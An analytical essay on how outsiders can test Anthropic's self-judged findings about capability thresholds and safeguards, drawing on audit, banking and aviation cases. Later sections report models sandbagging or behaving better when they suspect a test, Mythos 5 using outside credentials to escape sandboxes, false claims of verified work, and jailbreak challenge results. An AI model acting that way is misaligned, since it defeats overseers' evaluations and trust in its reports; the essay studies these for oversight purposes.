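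Karnofsky saw this happen with the protections for higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross those thresholds within about two years, and the policy seemed to require protection against theft by states. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause that might last for years, or restrictions on the models that would amount to the same thing. Staff could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the models did not cross the thresholds. The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 was gone. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have improved the company's security in general.

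Karnofsky also does not think that a lone pause would have worked as a warning. A company may lose the ability to prove that its models are safe long before it can prove that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on ASL-3, it still could not prove either for biology. Karnofsky expects that if it had paused at the start of that period, most people would have thought it deluded, and competitors would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in future, but doubts that anyone can describe the circumstances precisely enough to promise one in advance.

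Much of this is persuasive, especially the point that a target nobody can reach gives staff little help in deciding what to do. But the argument also supports much of the critics' case. If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's findings, one remedy was to have someone else make them. Anthropic chose instead to remove the automatic pause. One critic, whose argument thezvi relays, takes this as a bad sign for self-government in general, because it shows that a company cannot trust itself to measure honestly when a pause is at stake.

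Removing the automatic penalty could make a halt more or less likely. In the illustration, Anthropic admitted that Model X was past the threshold and inadequately protected 35% of the time, and halted 8.4% of the time overall. Suppose that without the penalty it admits the problem 80% of the time. It would then halt as often as before if it halted after about one in ten admissions. It would also tell the public about the danger more than twice as often, and governments or customers could act on that even if Anthropic did not. Whether version 3.4 is better than version 2.2 therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic has become more candid, which nobody outside the company can yet measure well.

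### How to tell "met" from "merely judged met"

A favourable finding is strong evidence only if inadequate safeguards would probably have failed the same test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good safeguards pass Anthropic's review 95% of the time and bad ones pass 50% of the time. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are good should raise that to about 66% after a pass. If bad safeguards passed only 5% of the time, the reader should raise it to 95%.

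A reviewer who has never failed a safeguard may have seen only good ones, or may be unable to recognise a bad one. Anthropic could therefore make its findings more convincing by showing how often its reviewers fail a safeguard, and by including systems with known weaknesses in its tests.

It also helps if the company sets the pass mark before it sees the result. Anthropic did something like this with a February 2026 goal, listed in its archive of former goals. It promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bounty programme, then tested an automated system against bounties it had run between April and September. But the criterion was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which still leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic itself declared the goal complete on 6 October.

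Dates also help show whether the rule worked. If the records show that staff finished a control in March and the company approved the model in April, the rule may have worked as intended. If the company narrowed the standard in the week of the approval, it matters whether the safeguards would have met the older version.

The best evidence would come from people who repeat the same test and have no stake in the result. With Model X, an outside team could try to extract the same dangerous information under the same time limit. A large gap between the team's results and Anthropic's would suggest that Anthropic had judged the standard met when it wasn't. If outsiders repeatedly got results similar to Anthropic's, it would matter much less that Anthropic judged itself.

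### What happened when other firms certified themselves

Researchers ran almost exactly this test on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required plants to submit pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

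Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the researchers finding more honest auditors.

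This is the strongest evidence of the three cases because plants were randomly assigned to the new arrangement. But the researchers changed several things together, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from independent payment and how much from the repeated measurements. Particulates also have a numerical limit, and anyone with the right equipment can remeasure them. Anthropic's standards are vaguer, which leaves more room for both honest error and bias. Gujarat's auditors were at least separate firms from the plants, whereas Amodei and the RSO approve their own company's Risk Reports.

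Banks come closer to this because they calculate some of their own risks. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks could use internal models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, which helped to determine how much capital the bank had to hold. Lower estimates saved the bank money. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved their portfolios to the new system at different times, so the paper could compare loans under internal models with loans that the same bank still held under the older, simpler rules.

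Banks systematically understated the risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that the banks' internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans under the internal models defaulted more often than other loans, even though the models rated them as safer. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their staff knew about the extra risk and priced it in while reporting a lower figure to the regulator.

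That finding weakens the reply that a company knows its own systems best. The banks probably did know their own loans best, but their official estimates did not reflect that knowledge, and the bias remained even though supervisors had approved the models. However, the banks were not a random sample, and the financial crisis made defaults in this period unusual, although comparing loans within the same bank deals with part of that problem. A bank could also shade thousands of estimates slightly and attract little attention, whereas Anthropic makes a few prominent findings that many critics read closely. But regulators could check the banks' estimates by waiting and counting the defaults, while checking Anthropic's estimates of catastrophic risk that way would mean waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

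The Boeing 737 MAX shows how self-certification can fail even when an outside authority has the power to refuse approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed selected Boeing employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

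*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a failure within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

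A single disaster cannot show how often delegated certification fails. The committee investigated the 737 MAX because it crashed, but the FAA had used similar arrangements for decades on aircraft with very good safety records. Investigators also found mistakes in design, training and maintenance that an independent certifier might have missed. Still, the case is evidence that an outside body with legal powers is not enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash, when regulators in many other countries had already done so.

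## How to test a finding that a danger threshold has not been crossed

If Anthropic finds that a model is below every threshold, it does not have to consider stronger safeguards. In the Model X illustration, the company could continue on this finding alone in 30% of cases, without anyone examining a classifier or an access control. The finding has fewer consequences under version 3.4, but it still affects which protections Anthropic plans to apply, whether its promises about competitors can delay a model, and when it must send a heavily redacted Risk Report to an outside reviewer.

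A reader can test a finding like this by asking, in order:

1. What exactly does the threshold say, and when did Anthropic last change it?
2. What did Anthropic measure, and how hard did it try to draw out the model's abilities?
3. What result would have counted as crossing?
4. How much of the conclusion rests on judgement?

Suppose Anthropic reports that Model X answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly and is therefore below the biology threshold. The score does little to support that conclusion if the threshold concerns practical help in a laboratory, if safety training made the model refuse a third of the questions, or if nobody decided beforehand what score would be too high.

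Anthropic used to decide more of its testing in advance. Version 1.0 of its policy specified the tests and required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with ones it thought better, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first.

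In Version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the specified tests and the fixed margin, and instead asked staff to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. These reasons are reasonable, but after the change a reader will seldom find a result that Anthropic had promised to treat as crossing the threshold.

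### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6: replacing a junior researcher

For Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only AI researcher. Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed it.

Anthropic's automated tests were no longer much help, because Opus 4.5 already scored close to the maximum on all of them. Anthropic also asked staff who used the model heavily how much more productive it made them. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a median answer of about two times and a mean of more than three times. The mean is higher because some people gave much larger estimates.

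These numbers don't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. A researcher could work twice as fast with Claude whether Anthropic's conclusion is right or the model could do the whole job of a junior colleague. One outside safety researcher agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold but found the published evidence fairly weak. This researcher relied partly on earlier models and on independent measurements of the length of task that Claude could complete, and would have been much less sure from the system card alone.

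METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, reached a similar view of the evidence in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing was poor, and because METR's earlier research had shown how badly people answer questions of this kind. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small mistake that can matter in a small survey.

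METR's more important objection was that AI could speed up research a great deal before it fully automated anyone's job. A survey could correctly find that nobody at Anthropic thought Claude could replace a colleague, and still miss that speedup.

So by February 2026 the finding rested largely on what Anthropic's staff thought of the model after working with it, as the company acknowledged in its remark about subjective assessments. Two weeks after clearing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold. One of the new thresholds, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, is similar in spirit to the old one, and Anthropic believes that several of its past models would meet it. A revision can therefore move models above a threshold as well as below it. But the same rewrite removed the general pause rule, so meeting the new threshold had much smaller consequences for Anthropic.

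### Mythos 5: when the tests no longer rule anything out

AI would cross the current threshold for automated research by replacing Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress, which means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the effective gain is ninefold (3 × 3). A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

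Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, concludes that the model met neither condition. Mythos 5 passed the mark set by the best human performance on all but one of the company's automated research tasks. For example, it made a small language model train about 70 times faster, where a fourfold gain represents four to eight hours of human work. The exception was a compiler task, on which it scored 85.3% against a mark of 90%. Anthropic accepts that these tests no longer show that its models fall short.

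The tests could also be unreliable. Anthropic found that it had run the language-model task on different types of processor, which affected the measured speed. When it repeated the task on consistent hardware, Opus 4.7's score rose by 46%.

Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience to judge whether Mythos 5 could replace researchers. It used Claude to look for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. The model told one user that a reporting workflow was "verified end-to-end", but it failed as soon as the user ran it.

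Examples like this are more informative than another saturated test because they come from the work the model would have to take over. But Anthropic chose them partly for their severity, and it did not publish a comparable count of mistakes by its human researchers, who presumably also guess and sometimes forget to run their code. The examples show that Mythos 5 was unreliable, but it is hard to tell from them how far it was from being able to replace those researchers adequately.

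METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Anthropic correctly described this as consistent with its own finding, although METR's answer was considerably more tentative.

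Anthropic measured the pace of progress with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview, released in April, scored well above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed that jump to factors other than AI-accelerated research. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the new trend starts. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, sets out two of Anthropic's estimates. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, progress becomes 1.86 times as fast, rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts at Opus 4.6, progress becomes 4.28 times as fast, rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, although this larger figure depends on a single jump over two months.

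Anthropic could use Mythos 5 to check whether the acceleration was continuing. The model scored 161.3, against 158.9 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 points a year, close to the old rate, so Anthropic's view that progress had jumped only once was plausible. But the margins of error were about four points either way, more than the whole gain. Anthropic could not tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace with only two months of data. It also consulted internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept some of them private for competitive reasons.

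### Opus 5.5: leading 26% of the work without doubling the pace

Anthropic found in July that Opus 5 had not crossed the automated research threshold, and in September it concluded the same about Opus 5.5. Both times, it saw no sustained doubling of progress. But in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

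Both statements can be true, because the share of work that Claude leads is different from the overall speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, a year's work would take 0.74 years, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On these assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the speed.

Researchers also use Claude for work that they lead themselves. If Claude makes that remaining 74% go 1.5 times as fast, a year's work takes 0.74/1.5, or about 0.49 years, so research is slightly more than twice as fast. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with either answer. It may also exaggerate the effect if Claude mostly leads easier or less important work.

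Even if researchers work twice as fast, AI progress may not double in speed, because experiments need computing power and researchers may run out of good ideas. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a related argument, starting from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he estimates that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is much smaller than eightfold, probably in part because people write a lot of less valuable code once code is easy to produce. His estimate is also of productivity, whereas Anthropic had clarified in April that its threshold concerns the pace of progress in AI capabilities.

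Anthropic narrowed the definition again in July. The threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Suppose the pace would have halved without Claude but holds steady with it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but Anthropic would record no crossing. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. This is a sensible aim, but a reader who sees "not crossed" could easily conclude that AI was contributing much less than it was.

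The September finding did not last long. Anthropic had invited METR to examine the August Risk Report's claim that its models had not reached the threshold, and METR spent 11 weeks doing so, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows how far productivity estimates can be from the measured pace.

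METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR considered this figure uncertain. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Outsiders can therefore check the claim that progress sped up much better than the claim that AI caused it.

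Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold.

This does not prove that the September finding was dishonest or even wrong. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. An estimate with no upper limit cannot rule out a doubling, and METR's later interval also included a twofold speed-up. Anthropic had to judge from an uncertain estimate whether the model had crossed the threshold, and decided that it had not.

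Two details of the threshold made that decision more favourable to Anthropic than it might have been. Version 3.4 counts a doubling that the company observes *or expects*, so the absence of a sustained doubling in past data would not be enough to show that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The result also depends on which models are in the data. METR included three unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July, and thezvi says that adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A reader can ask whether a finding covers every model the company has trained or only those that customers can use.

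### Mythos 5 and novel weapons: help or replacement

Anthropic's upper threshold for biology has shifted from how much a model helps towards whether it can replace an expert. Version 2.1 set the threshold at models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of a moderately resourced state. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, sets it at models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to new weapons. The model would have to supply that expertise all the way from a weapon's design to its use. According to the changelog, the May revision made the threshold "better track the threat model of concern".

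Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold. It said that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold.

The strongest evidence that the threshold had been crossed came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. All six pairs used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

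Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but six pairs are very few. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The test could easily have missed a modest advantage for specialists. Planning a defence for a crop also differs from building a weapon that could kill millions of people.

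But Mythos 5 was weak at producing new ideas and tended to carry on with plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the designs would work. The company had set scores for "notable capability" on some of the automated tests, and Mythos 5 passed several, but Anthropic had not said what combination of results would mean the threshold had been crossed. That left a judgement about how to weigh the crop exercise against the flawed plans, and for system cards Anthropic gives the final decision to the RSO.

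The wording of the threshold could have decided the result. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and would materially increase their chances of success. If the threshold is whether the model helps threat actors, that comes close to saying that Mythos 5 has crossed it. If the threshold is whether the model can replace experts, Anthropic could reply that experts still had to correct the model's work, even though it thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The May revision could therefore have changed the result to the extent that the wording it removed was still about help. Anthropic published a marked-up copy with version 3.3, so the most direct check is to apply the deleted wording to the evidence for Mythos 5.

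There is a good argument for the new wording. Almost any excellent research tool will help experts significantly, so a test based on whether a model helps them could include models that add little danger. The timing is still awkward, because the revision came only two weeks before the system card, when Anthropic probably already had some idea of what Mythos 5 could do. The revision would be more convincing if Anthropic had also reported what it would have concluded under the old wording.

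Anthropic was not fully confident about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the lower or the upper biology threshold. It took its usual cautious view of the lower threshold and applied ASL-3, but it treated the upper threshold as not crossed. Anthropic admitted that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

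The finding may have made little difference to the release. For models past the upper threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, already had classifiers that restricted advanced biology. Under version 2.2, such a model would instead have needed ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic never defined.

### Models that recognise tests

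All of this evidence is weaker if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. It might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and appear less capable than it is. It might also behave unusually well, which would make a misaligned model look safe.

Anthropic found some signs of the first problem in Mythos 5. A version without safety training considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions much, and its monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging. To mislead the company about automated research, a model would also have had to hold back consistently across many tests and weeks of everyday work, which seems unlikely for now.

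A model may behave well because it believes it is being tested, which is probably the more serious problem, especially for the threshold on misaligned systems. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent that belief and rerunning the test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly willingness to cooperate with misuse, as thezvi describes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

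Mythos 5 said it suspected a test more often than earlier models did, and it sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic used its own real code in its tests to try to make them harder to recognise. It concluded that recognition was unlikely to have undermined its overall assessment, but it expected the problem to grow.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations low, after rating the comparable risk from Mythos 5 very low.

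The same models did much better in a test of whether they would break out of a restricted computer environment. Anthropic gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour out, or Mythos 5.2 may have become better at noticing that someone was watching. Opus 5.5 scored almost as well, at 3.3%, while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. Anthropic could get stronger evidence by repeating the test with the model's recognition of tests suppressed, and by checking how often Mythos 5.2 breaks similar restrictions in ordinary work.

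## How to test a finding that safeguards are adequate

Once Anthropic treats a model as dangerous, it has to judge whether the protections are good enough. Engineers who build nuclear plants or railway signals answer this kind of question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Version 2.0 introduced Anthropic's process for judging safeguards, which the company described as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

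A reader can check such a case in four steps. The examples use Model X, the imaginary model whose testers find a jailbreak about once a week.

| Part | Question | Weak answer for Model X | Stronger answer for Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is safe, for what use and against whom? | Model X is safe to release | A biology graduate cannot get sustained help with a weapon |
| Standard | How good must the protections be, and who last changed that? | The protections must be robust | Skilled testers need at least 40 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions |
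| Evidence | Did the company test the system that customers will use? | An earlier version did well | Outsiders tested the release version |
| Failure condition | What result would overturn the finding, and what would the company do then? | The company will keep watching | If testers need less than 40 hours, the company blocks all advanced biology until it has fixed the problem |

Stating in advance what would count as failure is especially important when a company judges its own safeguards, because it makes a failing result harder to explain away.

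### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Opus 4

The fullest public example is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. The company had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it activated the protections as a precaution and kept open the option of returning to ASL-2.

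In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, those using Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. That was slightly below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set for ASL-3. The 63% score had a margin of 13 points either way, which alone would allow a ratio anywhere from 2 to 3, so caution was sensible.

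Version 2.2 treated a model as having crossed the capability threshold if Anthropic could not rule that out, so ASL-3 applied in full. The policy required protections that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) turns this requirement into the tasks of identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way.

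Anthropic worried most about a novice who finds a universal jailbreak (one that works on most dangerous questions) online. It assumed the novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It was less sure about someone who gets a good plan in one short session and then works alone, and it provisionally left that case out of its main analysis. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

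The claim was fairly narrow. It was that ASL-3 had made it much harder for a novice to get sustained help with a biological weapon through a public jailbreak. Someone who reads only that Opus 4 "met the ASL-3 standard" could easily assume much more.

### How strict the standard was

Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably read the standard in several ways. It chose a "largely qualitative" reading because nobody had good statistics on how often AI would help someone build a weapon. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every route or stop every attack, because the policy was meant to be proportionate and already assumed that some attacks would get through.

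Anthropic was right that requiring perfect protection would be absurd, but a safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still fall far short of perfect. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak for a leading model. A moderately good classifier would therefore have been a large improvement, but that does not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Version 2.2 set seven criteria for the protections on a released model. Most of them left the pass mark to Anthropic:

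| Criterion | What Anthropic offered | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Map the threats | Advice from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others; it kept the details internal | Whether it had found the main routes |
| Use several layers | Training to refuse, live classifiers, later checks on conversations, bounties | Whether one fault could disable several layers |
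| Attack the system | Large public tests of earlier classifiers and smaller tests of the release version | How much effort a jailbreak should take |
| Fix weaknesses quickly | A method for retraining a classifier in under an hour | How quickly a fix must reach customers |
| Monitor | A list of warning signs and a 30-day limit for the RSO to act | How bad each sign must get |
| Control trusted users | Manual vetting, security rules and searches for leaked access keys | Whether vetting protects as well as classifiers do |
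| Cover partners' systems | The same classifiers and access rules; it kept the full documentation internal | Whether partners' protections are equivalent |

The security standard had four criteria: threats, security controls, audits and partners' systems. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. One of them requires employees to have a physical key, a reason and a second person's approval to access the weights. Model X still lacks this control.

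Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit gives staff time to notice a theft. If a model's weights filled a terabyte and a thief could take only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would last 100 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough only over time. It was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

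The policy expected 5–10% of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. This shows that Anthropic put in the effort, but a company with that level of staffing can still have a badly protected server. Anthropic needed only plans for audits, but it went somewhat further, as outside auditors had already reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements.

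### Which insiders the standard left out

Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, and the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The older wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers threats from a brilliant hacker in the sales department without such access, but not from an ordinary engineer who can request it.

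Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without showing that it could stop the employees best placed to steal a model. Its access rule makes theft harder for them by requiring a colleague's approval. The rule might even have been enough under the older wording, but Anthropic argued only that it met the new wording.

### What the attack tests showed

The largest test was a public challenge in which people tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that kept most of the detail in the model's answers.

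This is good evidence that a novice would struggle to find a jailbreak alone. It is less reassuring about the danger Anthropic ranked highest, a jailbreak that someone else has made public. If one of the four had posted their method, the biology graduate could have skipped the 50 hours. Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a jailbreak so that finders would report it rather than post it.

The challenge also tested a different system from the one used on Opus 4. Its questions concerned chemical weapons, while Opus 4's classifiers guarded against biological ones. Anthropic warned that the release classifiers might be easier to beat than those in the challenge because they were smaller and had to block fewer harmless questions.

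Anthropic did run smaller tests on the release version. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 dangerous biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them, letting around 30 through. The new classifiers also stopped 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older system. These results show that Anthropic had learned from past attacks, but a determined attacker will also try new ones.

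Anthropic added that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, its graders counted the important details in each answer. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers averaged about 69% as many as an unguarded model's. Anthropic described the unguarded answers as consistently much better, yet on one question the jailbroken ones scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic acknowledged that testers moved on once an answer passed and might have extracted more if they had kept trying. It called for more research into how much a jailbroken model would help an attacker.

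### What would have counted as failure

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to specify in advance the evidence that would show the system was "operating within the accepted risk range". In its report, Anthropic listed things it would watch, such as public jailbreaks, leaked access keys and the price of jailbreaks on black markets. It did not say at what level any of them would become unacceptable.

Anthropic came closest to stating a failure condition when it forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It thought that if such jailbreaks were available "far more frequently", it would very likely notice and be able to consider costly fixes.

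Suppose the biology graduate works on a weapon for 90 days. On Anthropic's forecast, they could have a working jailbreak for 9 to 18 of those days. If they need help with every failed experiment, they will often have to wait, and the help may be poor. But they could ask dozens of questions on a single day when the jailbreak works. Whether this obstacle is adequate depends heavily on Anthropic's assumption that help has to be spread over time.

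The forecast was still useful because other people could compare it with what happened. Anthropic promised that the RSO would investigate any change that could materially weaken the argument, and take "appropriate corrective action" within 30 days, but it called its list of possible responses examples, not commitments. It could have made the forecast a failure condition by promising, for example, to block all advanced biology if public jailbreaks were available on more than 20% of days in any month.

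Amodei and the RSO had to approve the safeguards, but neither report's main text names who approved them. The published reports also don't show whether Amodei or the RSO had doubts or asked for stronger evidence.

### How much confidence a safety case can carry

Even a careful argument can rest on a mistake, and this limits how small a risk it can establish. Suppose an argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then (0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,700. That is roughly six times the original figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. More red-teaming would do little to reduce it unless it exposed the flaw.

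Anthropic had a flaw of this kind for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, when its biological classifiers blocked nothing in conversations with contractors helping to train its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic later wrote that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

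A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if they fail independently, but if one setting disables both, they miss every attack made under that setting. The public challenge could not have revealed this, because it tested whether people could beat the classifiers, and the contractors didn't need to beat them.

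Anthropic used Claude to search the contractors' messages. The company found no evidence of misuse but was concerned that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, Webull reports. So the lapse may have done no harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But for nearly a year, its account of who could use its models without classifiers was wrong by tens of thousands of people.

Ordinary testing also kept finding weaknesses, as Anthropic had predicted. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic found that sustained work with the testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations could. This is a good reason to give a one-off test limited weight, especially if the testers had no inside information.

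### How the 2026 Risk Reports argue adequacy

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has argued that the remaining risk is low, instead of trying to show that its safeguards meet each criterion. Its February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", both for the risk its models added and for the total risk if every developer behaved as it did. Anthropic therefore did not base this rating on the argument that competitors were just as dangerous.

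Much of the reasoning came from the May 2025 report, including the assumption that a novice would need help for weeks or months. But Anthropic had changed several of the protections. It had raised the top bounty to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people took part each month. It had repeatedly altered the classifiers, partly to save money, and it generally ran a dedicated bounty before introducing a significant change.

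Anthropic had also given less priority to its later checks on conversations, because it hadn't found them useful enough. In May 2025 it had counted these checks among its layers of defence and its ways of monitoring the system. Dropping a measure that doesn't work is reasonable, but a safety case should then explain what replaces it.

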